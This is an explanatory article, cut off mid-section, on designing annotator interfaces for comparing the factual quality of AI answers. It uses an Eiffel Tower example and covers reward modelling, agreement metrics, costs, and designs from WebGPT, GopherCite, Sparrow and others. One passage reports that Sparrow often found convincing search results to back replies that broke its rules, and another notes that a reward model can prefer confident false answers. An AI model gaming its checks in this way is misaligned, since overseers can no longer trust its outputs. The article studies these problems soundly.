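# Designing annotator interfaces for comparing the factual quality of AI answers

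## What a fact-focused comparison is and why it is hard to collect

Companies that build language models train and test them partly on human judgements of their answers. The most common kind of judgement is a comparison, in which an annotator (a person paid or asked to judge model answers) sees two answers to the same question and says which is better, sometimes adding by how much or declaring a tie. The alternative is an absolute rating, which gives a score or label to one answer, sentence or claim by itself. In a fact-focused comparison, annotators should choose based on which answer gets the facts right. Whether they do depends a good deal on design: what the screen shows, which questions they have to answer, what sources they can use and how much time they have. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, calls interface design "more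 of an art than a science", because researchers have done little to study the effects of small changes.

Here are two answers to the question "When and why was the Eiffel Tower built?" Answer A reads: "Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower between 1887 and 1889 for the 1889 World's Fair, which marked the centenary of the French Revolution. The plan was for the tower to stand for 50 years." Answer B reads: "I think construction ran from 1887 to 1889, probably for the 1889 World's Fair. If I remember rightly, the permit was only for 20 years."

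A claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself. Answer A makes five claims and Answer B makes three.

| Claim | In A | In B | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction ran from 1887 to 1889 | yes | yes | yes |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower | yes | no | yes |
| The occasion was the 1889 World's Fair | yes | yes | yes |
| The fair marked the centenary of the French Revolution | yes | no | yes |
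| The plan was for 50 years | yes | no | no |
| The permit was for 20 years | no | yes | yes |

The 20-year figure comes from *How the Eiffel Tower Was Saved From Being Demolished* (Nittle, 2025), an article on the History channel's website. B is entirely correct, but it has little detail and tentative wording. A is more detailed and more confidently worded, with one error. An annotator who has never heard of the permit will see little reason to prefer B.

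### From a choice to a reward model

According to Lambert, annotators usually record their preference on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers often reduce these ratings to a record of which answer won, so much of the detail never reaches the model.

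One comparison is of little use by itself, since few people will ever ask that exact question again. Developers therefore use thousands of comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a question and an answer and puts out one number, r. Training adjusts the reward model until its numbers predict which answer people will prefer. The link between the numbers and the preferences is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace to the matching of players in games:

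$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own and can't be read as "mostly true".

For each comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the annotator chose. Suppose the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, which gives A a probability of about 0.73. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's.

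Comparison data also needs a rule for handling ties. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues entered each tie as a 50% label in their work on *WebGPT*, an OpenAI question-answering system that browses the web. This counts as half a win for each answer, so the penalty is smallest when the two answers' scores are equal. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, instead use older extensions of Bradley–Terry in which a tie is a third outcome with its own probability. Human data for testing such methods is scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had no real annotated ties and attributes this to the expense of collecting them. In factual comparisons, a 50% label also doesn't distinguish between two equally accurate answers, two equally bad ones, and an annotator who couldn't find out which was more accurate.

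With a trained reward model, developers can have the language model write, say, 64 answers to a question and keep the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-n. They can also use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Suppose that 73 annotators out of 100 pick Answer A. A reward model that fits their choices well scores A about one point above B, so best-of-n keeps A, and the next person to ask about the tower reads that it was meant to last 50 years. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative rather than correct, and sometimes both are wrong.

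*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between numbers matters, and it makes no difference who the annotator was. It adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions. For judging facts, the single number is probably the most harmful assumption. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the RLHF Book lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, notes that this number has to combine honesty, tone, format, length and taste, so a pleasing paragraph can make up for a false date. The model is still worth using, and Sun and colleagues call it common and successful, but its scores reflect whatever annotators attended to, even if that was confidence and detail.

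### Accuracy, support and usefulness

People who say that one answer is "factually better" can mean that it is more accurate, better supported or more useful overall. Factual accuracy is whether an answer's claims about the world are true. Support is whether a given source backs a claim. Overall usefulness is how well the answer serves the person who asked, which depends on the facts but also on clarity, completeness and whether the answer addresses the question.

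Whether a source supports a claim and whether the claim is accurate can have different answers, even in a case as simple as the Eiffel Tower. Suppose that Nittle's article is the annotator's only source. It supports the dates and the fair. It does not mention the centenary of the French Revolution, so that claim in Answer A is true but unsupported. The article is evidence against the 50 years, but the annotator has to make a small inference from "the permit ran for 20 years" to "nobody planned on 50", and some annotators will decline to make it. Further down, the article also mentions a 70-year extension of the permit, which could easily confuse someone skimming for a number. A careless travel page that gave 50 years would support the false claim.

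In practice, annotators mostly judge accuracy by looking for sources that support a claim, since they have no other way to check, for example, what happened in 1889. Under the instructions printed in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024), annotators were to count a sentence as factual only if they could find sources corroborating every claim in it. This rule is workable, but it treats a true claim that nobody can find sources for the same way as a false one. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases with the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". They collected 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about misleading stories on Japanese social media, and 29% of the claims ended up labeled "not enough information", although annotators had more than nine web pages per claim on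 average. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so the researchers also tied each label to a stated day.

Usefulness complicates the comparison in another way. Niwa and colleagues also marked how much each claim mattered to the question, and only a quarter of the claims answered it directly. Answer A's mistake is in a side detail. The user asked when and why, and A gets both right and adds two other true facts. An annotator could know about the 20-year permit and still find A more useful. That judgement is reasonable, but it isn't about factual quality. If the screen asks only "Which is better?", the developer can't tell whether the annotator missed the error or noticed it and preferred A anyway.

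### Why facts cost more than fluency

Lambert gives the standard reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is hard to dispute for fluency and tone, because everything the annotator needs is on the screen. The argument is much weaker for facts, because the annotator cannot determine how long the permit ran by rereading the two Eiffel answers.

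Reading and comparing two long answers is laborious even before the annotator looks anything up. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of an interface for this task, describes the steps involved. The annotator reads the conversation and both answers, works out which passages correspond, goes back and forth between them, and weighs the differences to make one choice. People skim, forget what the first answer said, or fail to match up the parts that conflict.

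Factual errors are also harder to notice than broken grammar, because a false detail such as "50 years" looks ordinary in a sentence about a tower. Nakano and colleagues never directly measured how often their system made up plausible details like this, because their annotators had trouble spotting the subtle ones.

Careful checking is expensive. In Niwa and colleagues' study, three professional annotators judged every claim separately, each with up to ten preselected pages to consult. Each judgement took about three minutes, and the three together cost about USD 7.50 per claim. The answers averaged 11.3 claims, so at those rates, checking both answers in a pair would take each annotator more than an hour and cost around USD 170 for all three. A contract of roughly USD 500,000, which Lambert describes as a smaller data contract, would buy fewer than 3,000 such pairs, whereas the WebGPT reward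 models were trained on about 16,000 pairs.

These figures could overstate or understate how hard the work usually is. Questions drawn from circulating misinformation are probably harder than average, and the annotators also had to copy out the passage they relied on, but they did not have to search for pages themselves. They cited only 667 of the 10,011 distinct pages in the candidate sets, which gives some idea of how much irrelevant material surrounds the useful evidence. The work is harder when nobody has preselected the pages. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a collection of fact-checked model answers, began with a trial in which its creators annotated ten examples themselves, with two people on each. It reports that the work was extremely time-consuming, that people risked missing the most relevant evidence because they could not read every page, and that annotators struggled to agree on how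 to split an answer into claims, which evidence to collect and what the evidence implied.

Comparing two answers does save some checking, because the annotator can skip claims that both answers make. In the Eiffel pair, these are the dates and the fair. The annotator still has to look up the company, the centenary and the conflict between 50 and 20 years, which would take perhaps nine minutes at the Japanese rate. Only the lookup for the conflict uncovers an error, and the annotator doesn't know that in advance.

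### What a good procedure has to do

Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind WebGPT, has stated the design problem in a general form. For a given kind of text, such as search snippets or a model's replies, the problem is to define a procedure that gives each text a numerical score for factual accuracy in its context, such as the question it answers. People must be able to carry out the procedure, and it should be as unambiguous as possible, so that different people arrive at the same score apart from unavoidable judgement calls. It should also be good to optimise, meaning that selecting the highest-scoring texts should lead to better outcomes than selecting by some other procedure. Hilton's version scores one text at a time, but the same requirements apply to comparisons, because a reward model turns comparisons into scores, which developers then optimise.

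One or two of these demands are easy to meet, but meeting all of them together is hard. Anyone can answer "Which is better?" about the Eiffel pair, but one annotator will judge by errors and another by completeness. "Which answer has fewer false claims?" is far less ambiguous, and B wins because it has none and A has one. But a reply of "no comment" has no false claims either, so a model trained hard enough on that rule would learn to say very little. Asking annotators to research each answer from scratch for as long as it takes might be the best target, but it would be too expensive, and two people searching separately can't be relied on to find the same pages.

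Ambiguous instructions lead to noisy labels, which Hilton notes hurt training and make annotators harder to monitor, since a developer can't tell a careless judgement from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. Hilton also acknowledges two limits of the project. Under Goodhart's law, any score eventually stops being a good measure if it is optimised hard enough. Research on procedures may also bring little improvement, because a wide range of them may be good enough while the real bottleneck lies elsewhere.

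### Measuring whether the judgements are any good

To find out whether annotators get the facts right, a researcher needs gold labels, which are careful reference judgements of the same items. Niwa and colleagues built theirs from three separate judgements of each claim. A verdict of supported or refuted took priority over "not enough information" because it came with a passage as evidence. Where supported and refuted conflicted, the majority verdict was used. Two more annotators discussed the 2% of factuality labels that these rules left open. As a check, two other people relabelled 50 claims, and both of their labels matched the original on 94% of them. This is reassuring about how well the first annotators read their passages but less so about how well they searched for them, because the checkers were given the same passages and the test would not have shown whether everyone had overlooked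 a better page.

Accuracy, the share of an annotator's judgements that match the gold labels, can make a careless annotator look reliable. Of the claims that Niwa and colleagues could label true or false, 21% were false, so an annotator who approved every claim without reading it would score 79%. Researchers therefore also need to measure the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong claims or answers that an annotator accepts as correct. For this annotator, it would be 100%. The false approval rate is often more informative than accuracy when the judgements are used to train a model to be accurate, because each false approval rewards an error.

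Raw agreement, which is how often two judgements of the same item match, can be high by chance. Two annotators who each approve nine claims in ten at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the maximum possible value of that difference. Those two annotators would get a kappa of about zero. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), which cites a kappa of 0.60 as a standard threshold for strong agreement, found high raw agreement but low kappa among three language models used as judges, on a category that all three almost always marked false.

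Researchers report agreement much more often than accuracy because it needs no gold labels, but high agreement does not show that annotators are right. Nakano and colleagues, who counted a tie against a non-tie as half a match, found 73% agreement between annotators. On a two-way choice, two people whose mistakes are unrelated would agree at about that rate whether each was right 84% of the time or 16% of the time. Mistakes about facts are often related, because people share misconceptions and respond to the same surface cues. If every annotator skips the lookup and picks the confident Eiffel answer, they will agree perfectly on a wrong answer, and calculating kappa will not reveal the error. Some figures reported as accuracy also measure only agreement. Shi and colleagues score their annotators against a "ground truth" made up of the most popular votes in an earlier dataset, so their figure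 measures agreement with previous annotators about helpfulness.

Repeat consistency is how often an annotator gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. When two judgements conflict, at least one must be wrong, so low consistency indicates errors. High consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy, because an annotator who always chose the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent.

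The last measure is minutes per judgement, which depends on what counts as one judgement. Niwa and colleagues' annotators took three minutes to judge one claim, with the pages already chosen. Nakano and colleagues' annotators took about ten minutes to compare two whole answers, but they judged claims against references that came with the answers and did no independent research. Deciding which procedure is more efficient also requires comparing the errors each one lets through. People who work faster tend to make more mistakes, so a new screen that halves the time may only have hurried the annotators.

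## The case for quick overall comparisons

The simplest design is to show two answers, ask which is better, keep the instructions short and collect as many judgements as the budget allows. Much of the best-known preference data comes from some version of this design. Developers who use it argue that a large set of rough judgements is worth at least as much as a small set of careful ones, even if annotators miss some factual errors, and that other methods may be better suited to teaching a model facts.

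### What its supporters argue

Quick comparisons are cheap. For *HREF*, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs of answers. Annotators took about 180 seconds per comparison on average (standard deviation 79 seconds) and called 4.9% of comparisons ties. They earned $16 an hour, or 80 cents per comparison. Having three people check every claim in one pair of answers, at the rates Niwa and colleagues paid, would cost as much as 200 of these comparisons. The gap is very large but a little misleading, since the 80 cents covers only the wage and some HREF tasks, such as writing a poem about tacos, leave nothing to look up.

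The savings can be used to collect more comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, more than five times the WebGPT team's total. Single judgements are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time. But purely random mistakes favour neither answer, so they tend to cancel out. If voters are split evenly between two models, the standard error of the win rate is about 5 percentage points with 100 votes and half a point with 10,000. A reward model benefits in a similar way even when nobody judges the same pair twice, because it fits one way of scoring to thousands of different pairs.

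Bai and colleagues hoped, but did not show, that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as worthwhile as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering. The crowd was small. When they first reviewed their annotators, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that most annotators share.

Another argument is that overall comparisons stay close to what users value. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, so they let annotators decide largely for themselves what "helpful" meant. A checklist might produce more consistent ratings but measure something users don't care about.

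Leaving the standard to annotators also spares developers from writing rules about truth, which are hard to get right even for simple questions. In one evaluation, Nakano and colleagues told annotators to accept an answer if it had been accurate at any point in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all correct answers to "Who is the current U.S. president?" Lyu and colleagues used the claim that Trump is the current president as their example of an inaccurate answer, but the claim became true a few weeks after they published. Annotators who only have to choose the better answer don't need a written rule for such cases, though they still have to settle them somehow.

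Finally, a developer can use quick comparisons for helpfulness and teach honesty another way. Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty, because they believed techniques other than pure human feedback might teach it more efficiently.

### Anthropic's two-response screen

Annotators in Anthropic's project chatted with a model about any task they liked. At each turn, the screen showed two possible replies from the model and a row of buttons running from A to B. The annotator chose the more "helpful and honest" reply, and the conversation continued from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

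The instructions were stricter about facts than the rest of the design. Anthropic told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and, in a longer guide, asked them to fact-check specific claims, treat every web link with great suspicion, and never reward the model for a falsehood. One worked example marked down a reply about introducing a dog to a cat because it included an invented statistic about 70% of pet owners. Yet Bai and colleagues write that they did not expect much fact-checking, and that annotators often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. These annotators apparently didn't take the few seconds needed to open a link, so they probably weren't looking up dates either.

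Pay may be part of the explanation. About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Anthropic paid them by the task, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge encouraged quicker conversations. The researchers also chose their regular annotators mainly for the quality and variety of their writing, on the theory that good writers would be good judges, and did not filter them by the accuracy of their choices.

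### InstructGPT's two pages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project split the annotators' work between two pages. On the first, annotators saw one answer at a time, gave it an absolute rating from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. In evaluations, they also marked "hallucination", but this meant made-up information in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should draw only on the text supplied. The false 50 years in the Eiffel Tower answer would not count, because the user supplied no text.

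The second page showed all the answers to the same request, and the annotator sorted them into columns from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality and dropped the tied pairs from training. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, because one ranking of 4 answers contains 6 pairs and one of 9 contains 36. But these pairs are strongly correlated, so they are less informative than the same number of separate judgements. The reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent.

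OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data. It reversed the order for the final evaluations because, as Ouyang and colleagues explain, truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about". They did not use this order in training because a model that learned to put truth and safety first would sometimes have to refuse requests, and they had not worked out when it should. Different applications carry different risks, and the model might start refusing innocent requests.

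The evaluation instructions defined a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. As an exception, annotators were to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it was about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. Answer A might qualify for this exception, even though its figure of 50 years is false.

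### ChatGPT and public arenas

OpenAI's ChatGPT also sometimes shows users two answers side by side and asks which one they prefer. Because the users made the request themselves, they don't have to guess what it meant.

Public arenas also use quick overall comparisons. Arena, formerly LMArena, was started by researchers at UC Berkeley and lets anyone type in a question and see answers from two anonymous models. Arena's *How It Works* instructs users to decide which answer "best fits your needs", without asking them to check facts. According to *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, an Arena help page updated in November 2026, users vote for the response they prefer. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing don't count towards the rankings, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the rest into scores. The company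 also says there that more votes make the leaderboard more reliable and representative.

The company defended the quality of its votes in a post published under the name LMArena. It said that its voters are unpaid, so they vote out of interest, and that they include experts whom labelling firms could not hire. Voters can call a tie or reject both answers, and they are under no pressure to vote when unsure. About 70% of each month's prompts are new, so a developer can't prepare a model for them in advance.

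These are good reasons to trust the votes as a record of what people like, but weaker reasons to trust them about facts, because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to. Someone who asks an arena when the Eiffel Tower was built knows better than any paid annotator whether the reply was useful, but is poorly placed to notice a wrong date. In 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by preference, and described factuality as one of the most persistent questions for users.

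Researchers still use much the same screen for paid work. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of individual differences in these judgements, put the conversation on the left, two answers on the right and a three-point scale underneath, with a tie as the middle option.

### Short instructions that mention facts

Short instructions can still ask about accuracy. The guidelines that Lyu and colleagues gave their annotators list five things to consider: whether the answer follows the instruction, whether it is helpful, whether its language is natural, whether it is accurate, and which answer the annotator finds more pleasing. One of their examples shows that a comparison can record which of two wrong answers is closer to the truth, which a true-or-false label on each answer cannot. The question asks for the average of five numbers, which is 4.8. One answer gives 5 and the other gives 4.75, and the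 annotator should choose 4.75 because it is closer.

The guidelines' other example is less reassuring. For the question of what type of rifle an AK-47 is, they rank a one-line answer above a long paragraph because the paragraph is verbose. They don't mention that the paragraph also gives the rifle's maximum rate of fire as 45 rounds per minute, when the real figure is around 600.

Nakano and colleagues went further in one evaluation of WebGPT, where they compared its answers with the highest-voted answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Their minimal instructions asked for three separate comparisons:

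- Accuracy: which answer is more factually accurate?
- Coherence: which answer is easier to follow?
- Overall usefulness: which answer would help the person who asked more?

To judge accuracy, annotators were told to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. They were warned that answers might contain subtle errors or made-up information, and told not to click any links in the answers.

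The team used this version instead of its usual detailed procedure for two reasons. The detailed criteria might not match what real users care about, and citations would have shown annotators which answer came from the model, since Reddit answers rarely include them. The team removed WebGPT's citations and hired new annotators who had never seen the detailed instructions. These annotators preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time.

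Nakano and colleagues nevertheless trusted this result less than their comparison with answers that people had written using the same browsing tool, where WebGPT won 56% of the time. They argued that judging accuracy without references is hard even with a search engine, because it often takes expertise. Minimal instructions also made it harder to know which criteria raters had used. Removing the citations did not fully hide which answer was which, since WebGPT and Reddit users write differently. And people on the forum want original, simplified explanations, which the researchers did not want to measure. The first two objections apply to any quick comparison of facts, while the others mostly concern Reddit.

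### Strength of preference

Many of these screens also ask how much better the chosen answer is. WebGPT used the usual five-point scale. On Anthropic's screen, annotators pressed a button near the middle when the replies were equally good or both had serious problems.

In principle, strength tells the reward model how far apart two scores should be. A developer could subtract a margin, m, from the gap in scores before calculating the penalty:

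$$\text{penalty} = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B - m)$$

In the earlier example, the annotator chose A, which the reward model already scored one point higher, and the penalty was about 0.31. If a "much better" rating has a margin of 1, the penalty rises to about 0.69, and training pushes the scores further apart.

The WebGPT and Anthropic teams made little use of preference strength. Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" with "better" before training. Bai and colleagues used strength only to exclude comparisons at the weakest setting, and weighted the rest equally. That is still useful because it removes pairs on which the annotator was close to guessing.

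When annotators compare factual quality, a strength rating can mean several things. One annotator might choose "slightly better" because the error in the other answer is minor, and another because they haven't checked and aren't sure. "Much better" might refer to accuracy or just to the amount of detail. Developers can learn more about factual quality from a strength scale if it belongs to a separate question about accuracy, as it did in WebGPT's minimal instructions.

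### The Eiffel Tower pair on this screen

On a quick-comparison screen, the two Eiffel Tower answers would appear side by side below the question, with a row of buttons underneath. An annotator can read both in less than half a minute. Both give the same answer to everything the user asked, so the annotator's choice will probably depend on A's extra detail and more confident tone.

The only sign of trouble is in the last sentence of each answer, where A gives 50 years and B gives 20. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied how people read such pairs by blurring all the text except what was under the mouse pointer. Three annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they later rejected, which suggests that they often made up their minds partway through.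 Annotators who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed, so skimming did not obviously make the labels less consistent. But they were judging helpfulness rather than factual quality, and two people can easily agree when both have skipped the last sentence.

The Eiffel answers are much shorter than the answers in that study, which averaged well over 100 words, so even a hurried annotator might read them to the end and notice the conflict. To resolve it, they would have to search the web for a page that mentions the permit, just to check a detail the user never asked about. An annotator paid a fixed fee per task has a good reason to skip the search and choose A. If they hesitate and press the weakest button, Anthropic's filter would remove the comparison. If A's confident tone and detail have convinced them, they will press a stronger button, and the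 comparison will go into the training data as a win for A.

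## The case for checking answers against cited sources

A developer can spare annotators the search for evidence, such as a page about the Eiffel Tower's permit, by having the model supply its own. The model searches for sources before it answers and quotes the passages it relied on, which the interface shows next to the answer. The annotator then only has to judge whether those passages support the claims.

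OpenAI built WebGPT around this idea in 2021, and Google's DeepMind followed with two systems in 2022. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use versions of the procedures, as Niwa and colleagues did with their preselected pages.

### Why support is easier to judge than truth

Nakano and colleagues give three reasons for judging whether cited sources support an answer's claims. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, which makes their truth very hard to judge, whereas comparing a claim with a cited passage mostly takes careful reading. It is also easier to write unambiguous instructions for that comparison, which is what Hilton asked of a good procedure. Nakano and colleagues therefore expect annotators to agree more, so that the reward model learns more from each label. Finally, the references remain useful after training because users can follow them too.

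For example, if the right passage from Nittle's article is on the screen, two annotators read the same sentence about the permit and only have to decide whether it matches the claim.

The drawback is that a quoted passage can be wrong. A developer who adopts this design relies on the model to quote mostly decent sources, or on annotators to notice when it doesn't.

### WebGPT's seven steps

WebGPT browsed the web through text commands, such as searching, clicking a link and quoting from a page. The system saved each quotation with the page's title and domain, and the model then wrote its answer from the question and the quotations. Annotators compared two such answers, each with its own references, in seven steps:

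1. Read the question and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered. A flag ends the comparison.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any reference the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and on coherence.
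7. Weigh everything up and give a final comparison for overall usefulness.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. For the final rating, OpenAI told annotators to use their judgement but to consider these points in roughly descending order of importance:

- whether the answer contains unsupported information
- whether it answers the core question
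- whether it offers additional helpful information
- how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
- how much irrelevant information it contains, which could rank higher in extreme cases.

Suppose both Eiffel Tower answers cite Nittle's article on the History channel's website, a reasonably trustworthy reference. The question is clear, so the annotator doesn't flag it. In Answer A, the annotator marks the dates and the fair as supported. The claims about the company and the centenary might pass as common knowledge, depending on the annotator. The 50-year claim fails because nothing in the article supports it, so the annotator doesn't have to decide whether a 20-year permit refutes a 50-year plan.

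All three claims in Answer B have support. In step 6, B does better at avoiding unsupported information, while A is probably more coherent. Both answers address the core question, so an annotator who follows the priority order should choose B. This reverses the likely result on a quick-comparison screen without requiring anyone to search for information. However, the order is only rough guidance, and annotators still base the final rating on overall usefulness, so some would choose A anyway.

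### What OpenAI collected and what it used

Nakano and colleagues collected 21,548 comparisons, 98% of them on questions from the Reddit forum for simple explanations. Each took about ten minutes, so the full set took roughly 3,600 hours. At the $16 an hour that Lyu and colleagues paid, each comparison would cost about $2.70. That is more than three times the cost of one of Lyu and colleagues' quick comparisons, but far less than the cost of having someone check every claim.

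Fifty-six freelancers did the work. Most had a degree, and the five most active did about half of it. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they didn't lose money by reading the references. Each began with a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every annotator. The researchers agreed with the annotators 74% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time.

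The 74% isn't directly comparable to the 63% that Anthropic's researchers reported for quick comparisons, because the questions and annotators were different and OpenAI's figure includes half-matches for ties. A fair test would give similar annotators the same pairs with and without references, but Nakano and colleagues report no such test. Their figures are consistent with references improving agreement, but don't establish that they do.

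For most of the project, OpenAI required annotators to complete all seven steps in only 10% of comparisons. In the other 90%, only the final rating was compulsory. Towards the end, the team dropped the question flags, which it felt annotators were overusing, and required ratings for unsupported information and coherence in every comparison. The ten-minute average therefore covers both full and partial checks, so a full check probably takes longer.

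The researchers used only the final rating for training. They tried making the reward model predict some of the other labels as well, hoping it would learn what annotators were looking at, but it did not get significantly more accurate at predicting the final rating on comparisons it had not seen. This suggests that the support labels added little to a prediction of which answer people would prefer. The labels could still have contained information about facts, since a reward model could get better at recognising unsupported claims without getting better at predicting preferences. The marking may also have improved the final ratings by making annotators look at the evidence first, but the researchers did not report testing that.

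### Two boxes to tick

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's simpler version, GopherCite, which searched Google and gave a short answer with one quotation from a page it had found. Software forced the quotation to match the page word for word, so annotators did not have to check for invented quotes. The screen showed two answers in blue boxes, each accompanied by a grey box containing its evidence and the page's title. The researchers left out the web address because they wanted annotators to judge the passage by itself.

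For each answer, the annotator had two boxes to tick:

- **Plausible:** the answer would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation.
- **Supported:** the evidence is "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true".

Annotators were not to tick "supported" if they needed any further information to be convinced, or if they happened to know that the answer was false. The second rule catches some errors that checking the quotation alone would miss, but it also brings back some of the disagreement that the design was meant to remove. If a bad source gave 50 years for the Eiffel Tower, annotators would reject the claim only if they knew about the permit.

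The annotator then chose the better answer. If one answer had both ticks and the other did not, the annotator had to prefer it. Otherwise, they could consider helpfulness, natural English and how little they had to read. This rule ties the comparison to the evidence much more closely than WebGPT's priority order does. Annotators who couldn't choose could say that both answers were good, that both were bad, or that they were unsure. Annotators also had to explain each choice in at least seven words. However, the reward model's comparison training treated ties as evenly split.

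Menick and colleagues screened their annotators strictly. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and only 24 reached the required 85% agreement with the researchers on plausibility, support and overall preference. Further rounds brought the pool to 113. Because the 85% was an entry requirement, it doesn't measure how well ordinary annotators would agree, but about three-quarters of the first group fell short of it even with this simple form.

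The "whole answer" rule suits short replies. One quotation about the permit would not cover the construction dates, so both Eiffel Tower answers might fail, and annotators would then choose between them on general helpfulness. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that some claims need several pieces of evidence and that others have no convenient quotation at all. For example, supporting the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require listing every president's occupations.

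### Deciding whether an answer needs evidence

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, was a chatbot, and much of what people say to a chatbot needs no citation. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues therefore first asked annotators whether the system should search the internet, before showing them any replies (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Annotators then saw four replies, two of them with a passage of roughly 500 characters from a web page. They judged whether each reply was plausible. For replies with evidence, they also judged whether the evidence supported the reply. For those without, they judged whether quoting facts from the internet could support it. They picked the best reply only after answering these questions for all four.

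Showing evidence can bias annotators' choices. Glaese and colleagues worried that annotators who saw only two replies would get into the habit of choosing the one with evidence, or the one without, and stop reading carefully. In their evaluations, they therefore compared three replies at a time: one from the model they were testing, one from a baseline that always searched, and one from a baseline that never did.

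For factual questions, annotators judged 78% of the best model's evidence-backed replies to be both plausible and supported. Unlike the WebGPT team, Glaese and colleagues found that extra labels helped their reward model predict preferences. They trained it to predict whether a reply was supported and plausible, and also used a label for cases where every reply was poor. The results may differ because Sparrow's annotators had to answer the support question for every reply with evidence, whereas WebGPT's could usually skip it, but the systems also differed in many other ways.

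Glaese and colleagues admit that annotators often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement. They also suspect that convincing evidence made some bad replies harder to eliminate. Sparrow had rules against giving medical advice and using stereotypes, but it often found convincing search results to support replies that broke them, partly because the researchers had not blocked forums.

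### The "according to" test

GopherCite's raters judge whether the evidence convinces them, so their answers depend on how easily they are convinced. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support more strictly, under the name Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement passes if a generic reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]."

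The statement first has to make sense by itself. In one of the paper's examples, a system replies "he was 25 years old" to a question about a musician's album, which in context means that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this, although the reader has to subtract one from the other. Other cases need more background. To accept that the *Lord of the Rings* films run for 558 minutes, the reader must add up three running times and know that those three films make up the trilogy.

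Rashkin and colleagues split the task into two stages. Annotators first saw the answer and any earlier conversation, without the source, and said whether they could understand everything in the answer. If they could, they then saw the source and said whether it supported all of the information in the answer. The researchers hid the source at first because people forgive an unclear answer when they can use the source to work out what it meant. An answer failed if it had misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail.

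Nine full-time annotators did the work, and five judged each item. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The table gives the results for the support question and the average time per item once the annotators had gained experience. The times include the first stage, and the two conversation datasets share one average.

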